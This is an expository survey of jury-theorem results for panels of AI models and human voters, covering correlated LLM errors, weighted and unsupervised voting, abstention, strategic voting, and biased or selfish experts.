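The members of the best jury had accuracies of 89.55, 89.51 and 88.75 per cent. If they had erred independently, their majority would have been right 96.8 per cent of the time, but it was right only 89.6 per cent of the time. Laddha and colleagues attribute the shortfall to shared mistakes, and their figures support this. At least two judges erred in 10.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 3.2 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was therefore about 0.24 if all three never erred together, and higher if they sometimes did.

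The five best judges came from only two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen3, so every jury had at least two members from the same family. The answer key may also have increased the apparent correlation. A program decided which solutions were correct, and Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that it may misclassify a few. All the judges who were right about a misclassified solution are counted as wrong.

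Debate made the judges less accurate. Three judges gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts over up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. The most accurate debate, among three copies of one model, scored 87.04 per cent, compared with 87.81 per cent for that model alone. The best debate among different models scored 3.29 points less than its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident but wrong judge can persuade the others to abandon a correct verdict.

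### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured shared errors among more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A group that fills its panel with the most accurate models may therefore get less independent evidence than it expects.

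Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite two further measurements. In the first, leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of multiple-choice questions. This range is hard to interpret without the models' accuracies, because two independent models would disagree on 18 per cent of two-option questions if both had competence 0.9, and on 32 per cent if both had competence 0.8. The second comes from *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a study of evaluation panels in which nine judges were worth two effective votes. By the formula for the effective number of votes, this implies an average correlation of 0.44 between the judges.

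Errors can be at least as closely related when several voters are versions of one model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify speakers in audio recordings of city council meetings as officials or members of the public. They built three classifiers on it. They gave the first a few labelled examples from other meetings, the second recordings of people who spoke at about the same time in the same meeting, and the third recordings of the speakers immediately before and after.

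The three classifiers correctly classified 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 per cent of 1,761 speakers whom human annotators had labelled, and their majority vote correctly classified 87.7 per cent. The majority's lead over the best classifier was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). If the three had erred independently, the majority would have been right 94.3 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues report precision and recall for each pair of classifiers, from which one can calculate how often both were wrong. The average correlation between their errors is about 0.52, so the three classifiers were worth about 1.5 independent votes. All three misclassified 6.7 per cent of the speakers, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Some of this dependence was built in, because the third classifier also received labels that the second had produced.

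### Models with different strengths

A panel has more to gain when its members are good at different things. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine models with at most three billion parameters each, about a fifth the size of the largest judges in the previous experiment. The best model answered 75.0 per cent of 1,560 questions correctly, the second-best 66.6 per cent and the worst 24.4 per cent.

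The table gives accuracy in per cent for each type of question. "Answer shares" means that each model answered eight times and split its vote among its answers in proportion to how often it gave each one.

| Method | Exam subjects (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Science (ARC-Challenge) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.6 | 59.8 | 80.2 | 73.7 | 75.0 |
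| Best single model, most frequent of eight answers in mathematics | 72.6 | 64.7 | 80.2 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| Plain majority of nine models | 65.2 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| Equal weights, answer shares | 68.8 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 67.1 | 71.4 |
| Weights from labelled answers, answer shares | 74.3 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 72.7 | 76.2 |
| Weights estimated without labels, answer shares | 74.8 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 76.9 |

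The simple majority was 12 percentage points less accurate than the best model, because five of the nine models were right less than half the time. The weighted panel was 2 points more accurate than the best model (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 3.6). Its advantage over the best model was 20 points in mathematics, where that model was weak, and almost zero in science and everyday situations. Mathematics made up 120 of the 1,560 questions but accounted for about four-fifths of the overall gain.

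Under the expert rule, a group could have obtained much of this gain by picking a separate expert for each subject. OLMo 2 1B, one of the other models, answered 74.2 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly. A group that followed it in mathematics and the best overall model on everything else would have scored 76.3 per cent, close to the weighted panel's score.

The weighted panel also needed the answer shares. When each model gave only one answer, the panel was right on 72.3 per cent of questions with weights estimated without labels and 73.0 per cent with weights based on labelled answers, both below the best single model. A panel with correct log-odds weights cannot do worse than its best member if the members err independently and each member's competence is the same on every question. Neither condition held here. Rozza and colleagues found that the models agreed on wrong answers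 more often than they would if their errors were independent, and OLMo 2 1B was right on only 31.0 per cent of the questions about everyday situations.

### Estimating reliability without labelled answers

Rozza and colleagues estimated the weights from the pattern of agreement among the models, using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. They assume that each model gives the right answer with a fixed probability, its reliability, and otherwise picks one of the wrong answers at random. The method starts with a guess at each model's reliability. It uses the reliabilities to calculate the probability that each answer to a question is correct, uses those probabilities to revise the reliabilities, and repeats both steps.

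Suppose three models have estimated reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on questions with four options. On one question, the first model answers A and the other two answer B. A vote for an option multiplies that option's odds, relative to an option with no votes, by 3p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's reliability. The 3 appears because a model's errors are spread over three wrong options. Option A therefore gets a weight of 12, option B gets 4.5 × 2 = 9, and options C and D get 1 each. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 12/23 = 0.52 for A and 9/23 = 0.39 for B.

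The method then credits the first model with 0.52 of a right answer and each of the others with 0.39. A model's new reliability is its average credit over all questions. The two steps repeat, without using the answer key, until the reliabilities stop changing. A model's final weight is the logarithm of 3p/(1 − p), where p is its reliability, so on a four-option question the weight is positive if p is above 1/4.

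Rozza and colleagues prove that when models choose among three or more options, their agreement alone can distinguish a panel that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong, which is not possible with two options. The proof assumes that at least three models do better or worse than random guessing and that the method's other assumptions hold. With more options, accurate models agree with one another, while inaccurate ones scatter over several wrong answers.

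In the experiment, basing the panel's weights on labelled answers had no detectable advantage over estimating them from agreement. The panel with weights estimated from agreement was 0.6 points more accurate, with an interval of −0.6 to 2.0 points, including the uncertainty from refitting the weights. Estimating weights from agreement could therefore save a group the work of checking a large number of past answers.

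Shared mistakes can mislead this method, like any other estimate based on agreement. Rozza and colleagues tried a version that allows for a whole group of models being drawn to the same wrong answer, but it slightly lowered accuracy. Their standard version also gives probabilities that are far too high. They averaged 99.1 per cent for its chosen answers, which were right only 76.9 per cent of the time. It treats the models as independent and counts a model's eight answers to one question as eight pieces of evidence. A group could use the method's chosen answer but should not rely on the stated probability.

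### Many runs of one model

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently on each run. Taking the most frequent answer across runs is called self-consistency. If the settings stay the same, the runs on any one question are independent, and Condorcet's formula applies exactly to that question. But a model's chance of being right varies from question to question, and repeating a question does not change that chance.

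Suppose that a model answers two-option questions of three kinds.

| Share of questions | One run is right | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.95 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 20 per cent | 0.70 | 0.837 | 1 |
| 20 per cent | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0 |
| All questions | 0.75 | 0.778 | 0.80 |

A majority vote of five independent models, each with competence 0.75 on every question, would be correct with probability 0.896. A majority vote of five runs of this model reaches only 0.778, and adding more runs cannot raise it above 0.80. Across all questions, the correlation between two runs is 0.45, so even a million runs provide only about 2.2 effective votes.

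Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same model corrects occasional slips, such as an arithmetic error in one run, on questions that the model usually gets right, but it makes the wrong answer more likely to win on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Sasahara and colleagues point out that the votes don't show when this is happening. On two-option questions, a model that is right 20 per cent of the time splits its votes just as often, and just as unevenly, as one that is right 80 per cent of the time.

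In the experiment by Rozza and colleagues, taking the most frequent of eight answers raised the best model's accuracy in mathematics from 59.8 to 64.7 per cent. The weighted panel of nine models, also with eight answers each, reached 79.8 per cent. Over all questions, the panel led the best model with repetition by only 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 3.1, and it needed several times as much computation. Rozza and colleagues did not compare the panel with a larger single model of similar running cost, although many users would have to choose between those two.

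On multiple-choice questions, a single run already shows how much probability the model gives each option. The most frequent answer over many runs is the option with the highest probability, so repetition cannot improve the model's choice. The probabilities are still useful in a panel, because a model that gives two options similar probabilities can split its vote between them instead of giving it all to the slightly more probable one. This is probably why using answer shares raised the equally weighted panel's accuracy by 8.4 points. Replacing each model's single answer with its most frequent answer from eight runs, without keeping the shares, added only 0.1 points.

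### How much disagreement to expect

Someone who consults several AI systems sees whether they agree, but not whether the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often a panel will look divided, which they define as at least two votes on each side. They assume K independent advisers who all have the same competence p, above one half, on questions with two options. With q = 1 − p, the probability of a divided panel is

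1 − p^(K − 1) × (Kq + p) − q^(K − 1) × (Kp + q).

Even a very reliable panel is often divided, meaning that at least two advisers are right and at least two are wrong. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, yet the panel is divided about 61 per cent of the time.

As a panel grows, both a correct majority and a divided panel become almost certain. Sasahara and colleagues prove that which one approaches certainty faster depends on whether p, the probability that an adviser is right, is above or below 0.8. With K advisers and q = 1 − p, the probability that the majority errs shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K, and the probability that the panel is nearly unanimous shrinks like p^K. These rates are equal when p = 4q, or p = 0.8. If p is 0.7, a divided panel becomes more likely than a correct majority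 at fourteen advisers. If p is 0.8 or more, this never happens. The boundary has little bearing on whom to follow, because a divided panel can still have a correct majority.

Sasahara and colleagues report no data from real panels. They suggest using the formula as a baseline: if a panel disagrees less than independent advisers would, its members may be sharing errors. For example, two of the council-meeting classifiers disagreed on 11 per cent of the speakers, whereas independent classifiers of the same accuracy would have disagreed on 25 per cent. Easy questions can also reduce disagreement, so a group must allow for them before concluding that its members share errors.

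### Models that may abstain

A panel can also improve if its unreliable members abstain. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends Condorcet's theorem to agents who first learn how reliable they are. Each agent answers a series of practice questions and finds out after each one whether it was right. It then votes on the final question only if it is sufficiently confident that its competence exceeds one half. Karge assumes that each agent's competence is fixed and that agents err independently.

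He proves that the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows, if average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin and every competent agent has at least some minimum chance of voting. He also gives a lower bound on accuracy for groups of any size.

Karge tested the theorem in simulations, though not on language models. In one set-up, half the agents have competence 0.75 and half 0.35, and each answers nineteen practice questions. If agents start with no view of their competence and vote when they think it is probably above one half, about 99 per cent of the stronger agents vote but only 9 per cent of the weaker ones. This raises voters' average competence from 0.55 to 0.72. For fifty agents, a normal approximation puts the majority's accuracy at about 0.99, compared with 0.73 if everyone votes. Stricter thresholds eventually reduce accuracy, because the stronger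 agents also stop voting.

The formal limit guarantees an accuracy of only 0.17 for the same fifty agents, much lower than these results. Once nearly all the competent agents vote, longer practice also makes the limit weaker.

Karge presents the theorem as a possible way to reduce hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes make. But his agents decide whether to vote based on their overall record, so a model with a good record would still vote on a question it knows nothing about. Removing weak models also does not help when the remaining ones share a mistake, and shared mistakes were the main obstacle for the juries of strong judges.

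## Voters who share a goal but do not vote their own judgement

Simple majority rule and log-odds weights reach their calculated accuracies only if members vote honestly, meaning for the option that their own evidence favours. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that even members who all want the right answer may have a reason not to vote honestly. In their model, honest voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody can gain by departing alone). Since the members share one goal, this means that a single member could make the whole group more accurate by sometimes voting against their own evidence.

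### What a decisive vote implies

A vote is pivotal if it changes the group's decision. Under simple majority rule with an odd number of members, this happens only when the others are evenly split. A member who wants the group to decide correctly can ignore all other cases and ask which option is more likely to be right if the others are split, since the split itself may be evidence.

Suppose three jurors decide by simple majority. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and a wrongful conviction is as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Each juror independently sees evidence of guilt for 60 per cent of guilty defendants and evidence of innocence for 90 per cent of innocent ones. Evidence of guilt therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and evidence of innocence multiplies the odds of innocence by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25.

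Carla, one of the jurors, has seen evidence of innocence, and on that alone she should vote to acquit. But her vote matters only if the other two disagree. If they vote honestly, that means one has seen evidence of guilt and the other evidence of innocence. Together, the three pieces of evidence put the odds of guilt at 6/(2.25 × 2.25) = 1.19, so Carla should vote to convict.

If all three vote honestly, the jury is right about 64.8 per cent of guilty defendants and 97.2 per cent of innocent ones, or 81.0 per cent overall. If Carla always votes to convict and the others remain honest, the figures are 84.0 and 81.0 per cent, or 82.5 per cent overall. Either of her colleagues could achieve the same gain by doing this alone, but if all three do it, the jury convicts everyone and is right only half the time.

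The example depends on these jurors recognising innocence better than guilt. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, show that honest voting is always an equilibrium if the two options are symmetric in their starting odds, the cost of a mistake, each member's competence and the voting rule. A member is then equally likely to be pivotal whichever option is right, so being pivotal is no evidence for either. This holds even if members differ in competence and the rule does not adjust for the difference. Acharya and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, also reverse Austen-Smith and Banks's finding for large electorates by adding voters who receive no information about either option.

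### Unanimous juries

Under a rule that requires unanimity to convict, a juror's vote can change the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. Suppose a jury has twelve members with competence 0.6, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at first. If the other eleven vote honestly and all vote to convict, their votes put the odds of guilt at 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1. A twelfth juror who has seen evidence of innocence should lower these odds only to about 58 to 1. Timothy Feddersen explains in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that such a juror may reasonably vote to convict and in effect leave the decision to the others.

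If every juror did this, the votes would contain no information, and a unanimous vote would no longer be a reason to convict. In the equilibrium that Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer study, jurors with evidence of guilt vote to convict, while those with evidence of innocence do so only with some probability. At this probability, the other jurors' votes to convict are just strong enough evidence of guilt to offset a pivotal juror's own evidence of innocence. If convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, the probability is 0.83 for the jury of twelve. The jury then convicts 28 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 57 per cent of guilty ones. With honest votes it would convict fewer than two innocent defendants in 100,000, but it would also acquit 99.8 per cent of the guilty.

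Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, conclude that a unanimity rule can make both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty likely, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people under this rule. With competence 0.6, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises from 21 per cent for a jury of three to 28 per cent for a jury of twelve, and approaches 30 per cent as the jury grows. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term Jury Paradox for the finding that this error does not disappear as the jury grows. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that both errors do disappear as the jury grows under any rule that requires a fixed share of votes short of unanimity.

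The result depends on how jurors weigh the two errors. If they consider a wrongful conviction a hundred times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, odds of 58 to 1 are not enough to convict, and the twelfth juror should vote honestly. The result also assumes that jurors vote once, without talking, and that anything short of unanimity means acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) allows for mistrials and communication among jurors. It identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and finds that under those conditions unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. Real juries deliberate, and many legal systems permit a retrial when jurors cannot agree, so the original model probably overstates the danger.

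### The best way to vote is also an equilibrium

Andrew McLennan pointed out in 1998 that when members share a goal, the combination of voting strategies that is best for the group is always an equilibrium. If one member could do better by changing strategy, the group would do better too, so the combination would not have been the best. Condorcet's conclusion therefore still holds when members vote strategically, because if honest votes make a large group almost certain to be right, some equilibrium is at least as accurate.

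The jury of three does best under simple majority when one juror always votes to convict and the other two vote honestly, and no juror can improve on this alone. But even the best strategies can do poorly under a bad rule. If a jury of twelve needs unanimity, each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, and both errors are equally bad, no combination of strategies is right more often than one juror deciding alone.

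A group may also settle on a worse equilibrium. Suppose the panel with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 uses simple majority rule but allows abstention, with a coin toss to break ties. If everyone votes, accuracy is 0.877. If one weaker member abstains, ties become possible and accuracy drops to 0.855, so nobody wants to abstain alone. If two abstain, accuracy rises to 0.918. It is an equilibrium for everyone to vote and also for exactly two weaker members to abstain, so the panel needs to coordinate to reach the better one.

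Changing the rule can remove the conflict between honesty and accuracy. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that honest voting is an equilibrium whenever the group uses the optimal rule, which is a weighted vote with a suitable threshold. If a member could raise the group's accuracy by voting differently, the group could keep that member's honest vote and build the change into the rule. The new rule would then be better than the optimal one, which is impossible. On the jury of three, the optimal rule is to convict if even one juror votes for guilt, since 6 exceeds 2.25². This rule is right 83.3 per cent of the time, and Carla can report what she saw without making the jury less accurate.

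Equal votes offer less protection against members voting contrary to their own judgement. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that honest voting is an equilibrium under an equal-vote rule only if no other equal-vote rule would be more accurate, or less harmful on average when one kind of error is worse than the other. Even under the best equal-vote rule, the committee may do better if a member does not vote honestly. In their example, one member of a committee of two is always right and the other nearly always. Before they vote, one option is slightly more likely to be correct, and the best equal-vote rule chooses it when the two disagree. The weaker member can then make the committee always right by always voting for the less likely option. If the expert also votes for that option, it wins. Otherwise the vote is tied and the more likely option wins, which is the one the expert chose.

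### When less informed voters abstain

In a 1996 article, Feddersen and Pesendorfer considered an election in which some people know the right option and others know nothing. Even though voting is no burden, the uninformed do better to abstain. If one informed and one uninformed person vote, the uninformed vote cancels the informed one half the time, and a coin toss then decides. The group is right with probability 0.75, whereas it is certain to be right if the uninformed person abstains.

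The same reasoning applies in larger elections. Informed people vote for the right option, so it is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind. A random vote is therefore more likely to change the result if it is for the wrong option. Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this the swing voter's curse. Abstaining may no longer be best if some people always vote for the same option, because an uninformed voter can then help by cancelling one of their votes.

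*Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) extends the model to citizens who all have some information. Each citizen's competence is drawn from a known distribution between one half and one. Citizens know their own competence but not anyone else's, and the number who take part is random. In equilibrium, everyone whose competence exceeds a threshold T votes honestly, and everyone else abstains.

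To find the threshold in a large electorate, let Q be the average competence of those who vote. A wrong vote can do harm if the right option is level or one vote ahead, while a right vote can help if the right option is level or one vote behind. McMurray shows that a wrong vote is therefore √(Q/(1 − Q)) times as likely to change the result as a right one. A citizen should vote only if their own odds of being right exceed this ratio, so the threshold satisfies

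T/(1 − T) = √(Q/(1 − Q)).

If competence is uniformly distributed, the average above the threshold is Q = (1 + T)/2, and the solution is T = 1/√2, or 0.707. About 41 per cent of citizens abstain. Average competence is 0.75, so some citizens of below-average competence vote. In McMurray's second example, where high competence is rarer, 48 per cent abstain. In his third, where even the best citizens are right only 51 per cent of the time, 44 per cent abstain.

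These shares approach fixed values as the electorate grows, even though a very competent citizen then has many better-informed peers. The threshold depends on the voters' average competence, not their number. Suppose competence is uniformly distributed and only citizens with competence above 0.99 vote. Their average competence is 0.995, and a wrong vote is about 14 times as likely to change the result as a right one. A citizen with competence 0.95 is 19 times as likely to be right as wrong, so this person should vote too. Better-informed people are usually right, but when one vote can change the result, about half of them must have been wrong.

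Even the presence of infallible citizens does not drive out everyone else. If they make up 20 per cent of the electorate and the others' competence is uniformly distributed, McMurray's condition gives a threshold of 0.79, and 42 per cent of the fallible citizens still vote. (He prints 0.75 and one half, because his calculation understates the share of voters who are infallible.)

McMurray proves that the most accurate way for the electorate to vote is an equilibrium of this kind. Forcing everyone to vote would reduce accuracy, and so would discouraging moderately informed citizens who choose to vote. Abstention crudely weights citizens by competence, giving a weight of one to those above the threshold and zero to those below it, and the group does not need to measure anybody's competence. With a uniform distribution, a large electorate with voluntary voting is about as accurate as one 28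 per cent larger with compulsory voting. Correct log-odds weights would improve accuracy as much as making the electorate 60 per cent larger, so abstention achieves nearly half of that gain.

The gain depends on people knowing how competent they are. McMurray notes that more people vote if they overrate their own competence. The model also assumes that people largely share a goal, since nobody has reason to defer to experts who want something else.

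Laboratory evidence on whether people reason this way is mixed. *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks* (Buechel and Mechtenberg, 2016) reports that Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) found that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model of abstention predicted behaviour well, and that Morton and Tyran (2011) found that less informed voters tended to abstain in favour of better-informed ones. But McMurray cites a 2011 experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which participants failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting.

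### Following an expert with a large audience

Instead of abstaining, an uninformed person can ask an expert how to vote. Buechel and Mechtenberg show that this can make the group less accurate even if every expert is honest. In their main example, five equally competent experts and four uninformed people decide by simple majority, and each uninformed person may receive a recommendation from one expert.

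The table shows what happens if everyone follows the recommendation they receive and each expert has competence 0.6.

| Who advises the four non-experts | Votes controlled by each expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the four abstain | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.683 |
| Four experts advise one each | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.683 |
| Two experts advise two each | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.671 |
| One expert advises all four | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.600 |

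When four experts advise one person each, any three experts still control a majority, so the advice does no harm. If one expert instead advises all four people, that expert alone decides the vote, as under the expert rule, despite being no better than the other experts, and the group loses the others' evidence.

A non-expert in that large audience would do better to abstain or vote against the advice, because their vote is pivotal only if the other four experts all oppose the adviser, in which case the adviser is probably wrong. But when two experts advise two people each, following the advice is an equilibrium even though it lowers accuracy, so rational voters may not correct the problem. Buechel and Mechtenberg show that the group can always avoid the loss if the non-experts abstain, which is also an equilibrium.

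They tested the model at the University of Hamburg. In the first study, 189 participants played these four versions repeatedly, with experts of competence 0.6. Non-experts followed the recommendations they received 80 per cent of the time when four experts had one follower each, 73 per cent when two experts had two each and 52 per cent when one expert had all four. Most of those who did not follow the advice abstained. Experts passed on their evidence 80 per cent of the time when there were four of them, and 61 per cent when one expert advised everybody.

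A second study used experts with competence 0.8 and added computer players who always recommended and voted for the same option. The non-experts could not tell whether their adviser was a computer player. They again followed advice less often when one adviser had a larger audience, but still too often to prevent a loss. When one expert advised everyone, the vote matched the majority of the experts' evidence significantly less often than when nobody received advice. The first study found no significant difference in direct comparisons, and only some evidence of a loss after allowing for how evenly the experts' evidence was divided.

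Advice also reduced uninformed voting, a benefit that the theory leaves out. Non-experts who received no recommendation still voted about 30 per cent of the time, and their votes were no better than coin tosses. Such votes were most numerous when nobody could communicate, because all four non-experts were then uninformed. A network of advisers with similar audiences can therefore help a group whose uninformed members would otherwise vote at random.

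## Experts whose aims differ from the group's

In the models so far, all members want the group to choose correctly, even when they vote against their own evidence. A misaligned expert has other aims and may give wrong advice on purpose. How much the group should trust such an expert depends on how often the expert knows the right answer and how often they report it honestly.

### Effective competence

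Suppose an expert identifies the right option with probability p but, with probability d, reports the opposite of what they believe. The report is right if the expert is honest and correct, or dishonest and mistaken. The expert's effective competence is therefore

(1 − d)p + d(1 − p).

If p is 0.99 and d is 0.1, the expert's effective competence is 0.892. The expert's log-odds fall from 4.60 to 2.11, so six rather than twelve unanimous dissenters with competence 0.6 are enough to outweigh the expert. More knowledge would barely help, because an expert who always knew the answer but was dishonest one time in ten would have an effective competence of 0.9, and six dissenters would still be enough.

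For a single decision, it makes no difference whether the expert lies in one case out of ten or there is a one in ten chance that the expert always lies. The difference matters a great deal over many decisions, because in the second case checking a single answer nearly settles whether the expert is dishonest. A right answer reduces the probability of dishonesty from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

An expert who wants to mislead the group on an important decision can build the same record as an honest expert by answering honestly whenever the question is minor or someone will check the answer. If the group initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the expert was dishonest, it should still put that chance at 10 per cent after a thousand right answers to such questions. Based on the record alone, the expert would get a weight of 4.60, but the correct weight on the important decision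 is still 2.11.

The table shows how accurate several rules are on an important decision when the panel has one such expert and twelve colleagues with competence 0.6.

| Rule | Expert is honest | Expert lies | One chance in ten that the expert lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rule | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.892 |
| Log-odds weights, expert's weight from the record | 0.990 | 0.012 | 0.892 |
| Log-odds weights, expert's weight from effective competence | 0.977 | 0.233 | 0.903 |
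| Simple majority rule | 0.840 | 0.667 | 0.823 |

With weights based on the record, the colleagues can overrule the expert only if all twelve agree, so the vote gives almost no protection against a lie. With the correct weight, nine of the twelve are enough, but average accuracy rises by only about one percentage point because the colleagues are weak and sometimes overrule an honest expert. Simple majority rule is the least accurate on average but by far the most accurate when the expert lies. On this panel, it becomes more accurate than the expert rule once the probability of a lie exceeds about 19 per cent.

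Random checks on important decisions would help, but rare lies are hard to distinguish from honest errors. An expert with p = 0.99 who lies in one decision in a hundred is right 98 per cent of the time instead of 99. The group would have to check about a thousand decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, if it accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

### Advice from a biased expert

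Advisers whose aims differ from the group's often want something close to what the group wants, such as a somewhat larger budget for their own department than the group would choose. Few want the group to be as wrong as possible. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study how much such an adviser can credibly tell the group. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because messages cost nothing to send and do not bind anyone.

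In the standard numerical case, the best budget for a project is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the adviser knows the exact figure. The decision maker wants to spend that amount, whereas the adviser wants to spend b more, and both know this. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual budget and the one they want.

The adviser cannot credibly report the exact figure, because if the decision maker believed such reports, the adviser would add b to every figure. A vague message, such as a range, can be credible because the adviser can exaggerate only by naming a higher range, which may raise the budget by more than the adviser wants. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges contains the best budget, and the decision maker chooses the midpoint of that range.

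At the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If b = 0.05, the most informative equilibrium has three intervals, with boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467, and the decision maker spends 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. When the best budget is 0.133, the adviser would like 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300.

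There are at most N intervals, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared distance from the best budget.

| Adviser's bias b | Intervals | Typical error if the decision maker acts on the advice | Error if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.057 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.126 | 0.050 |
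| 0.10 | 2 | 0.176 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.289 | 0.250 |

At a bias of 0.25, the adviser can't tell the decision maker anything useful. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, the decision maker does better when the adviser's preferences are closer to their own, provided that the two settle on the most informative equilibrium.

The last column supports the expert rule. In every row, the decision maker would do better to let the biased adviser set the budget than to keep control and rely on vague advice. An adviser who decides uses everything they know and misses the decision maker's target by only b. This holds only if the bias is known and limited, so it does not justify giving control to an expert whose aims are uncertain.

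A small bias does less harm when there are only two options. Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the project is worth approving if its quality exceeds 0.5. An adviser who knows the quality wants approval whenever it exceeds 0.4, and recommends accordingly. The recommendation is wrong only when the quality is between 0.4 and 0.5, so it is right nine times in ten. Recommendations to reject are always right, while recommendations to approve are right five times in six. The group should therefore never overrule a rejection, and should require less opposition to overrule an approval than it would if every recommendation had a 0.9 chance of being right.

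### When a second expert helps

When two experts know exactly the same things, consulting both is pointless if they are honest but may be useful if they are biased, because each can contradict the other. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) add a second expert to the cheap-talk model. Both experts know the exact answer and speak in turn, and everyone knows their biases.

If two experts are biased in the same direction, the decision maker gains nothing by consulting both and should ask only the less biased one. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in an earlier version of *A Model of Expertise*, give an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9. In one equilibrium, the two experts reveal which of four intervals contains the answer, but the longest interval covers about two thirds of the scale, and the typical error is 0.158. The less biased expert alone can also reveal which of four intervals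 contains the answer, with interval lengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the typical error falls to 0.091.

If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. An expert who wants a larger budget has reason to correct a rival's understatement. Even two experts who would reveal nothing when consulted alone can reveal the exact answer over part of the range. The 1999 version makes an exception for a pair of extremists, who reveal nothing alone or together. The published version adds that the experts may reveal everything if they can rebut each other in a longer debate.

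This suggests that a group worried about misaligned advice should choose advisers with opposing interests, whereas Condorcet's theorem supports choosing advisers whose errors are independent. These criteria can conflict, since the experts in this model check each other even though they have the same information. To apply the model, a group must also know the direction of its experts' biases. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a second expert will expose the first one's distortion or support it.

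### Experts who want influence

Some experts, such as pollsters rated on their past forecasts, care more about their standing than about the decision. The learning algorithms described earlier adjust members' weights according to their accuracy, but a member can sometimes gain more weight by misreporting what they believe than by reporting it honestly.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, consider experts who report probabilities. Suppose the algorithm penalises each expert by the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. An expert who believes the probability of outcome 1 is 0.49 and reports r has an expected penalty of

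0.49(1 − r) + 0.51r = 0.49 + 0.02r,

which is lowest at r = 0. The expert should therefore claim to be certain of outcome 0. If a second expert is certain of outcome 1, their honest reports of 0.49 and 1 would favour outcome 1, but the algorithm receives 0 and 1 and faces a tie.

A squared penalty removes the incentive to misreport, because the expected penalty is then lowest when the report equals the expert's belief. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, if each expert wants to maximise their own expected weight, honest reporting is the best strategy exactly when the update rule is a proper scoring rule. This remains true if experts collude to raise their total weight.

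Guaranteeing truthful reports makes the group less accurate if it cares about absolute errors. With honest experts, a deterministic algorithm can keep its long-run loss to about twice that of the best expert. With selfish experts, the best truthful deterministic algorithm in the paper guarantees at most 2 + √2, or about 3.41, times the best expert's loss. The standard algorithm's loss can be four times the best expert's or more in the worst case, because experts exaggerate. A truthful algorithm that chooses at random reduces the multiple to 2.62, compared with nearly 1 for honest experts. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild conditions, no algorithm can make regret per decision vanish when experts are selfish and loss is measured by absolute error.

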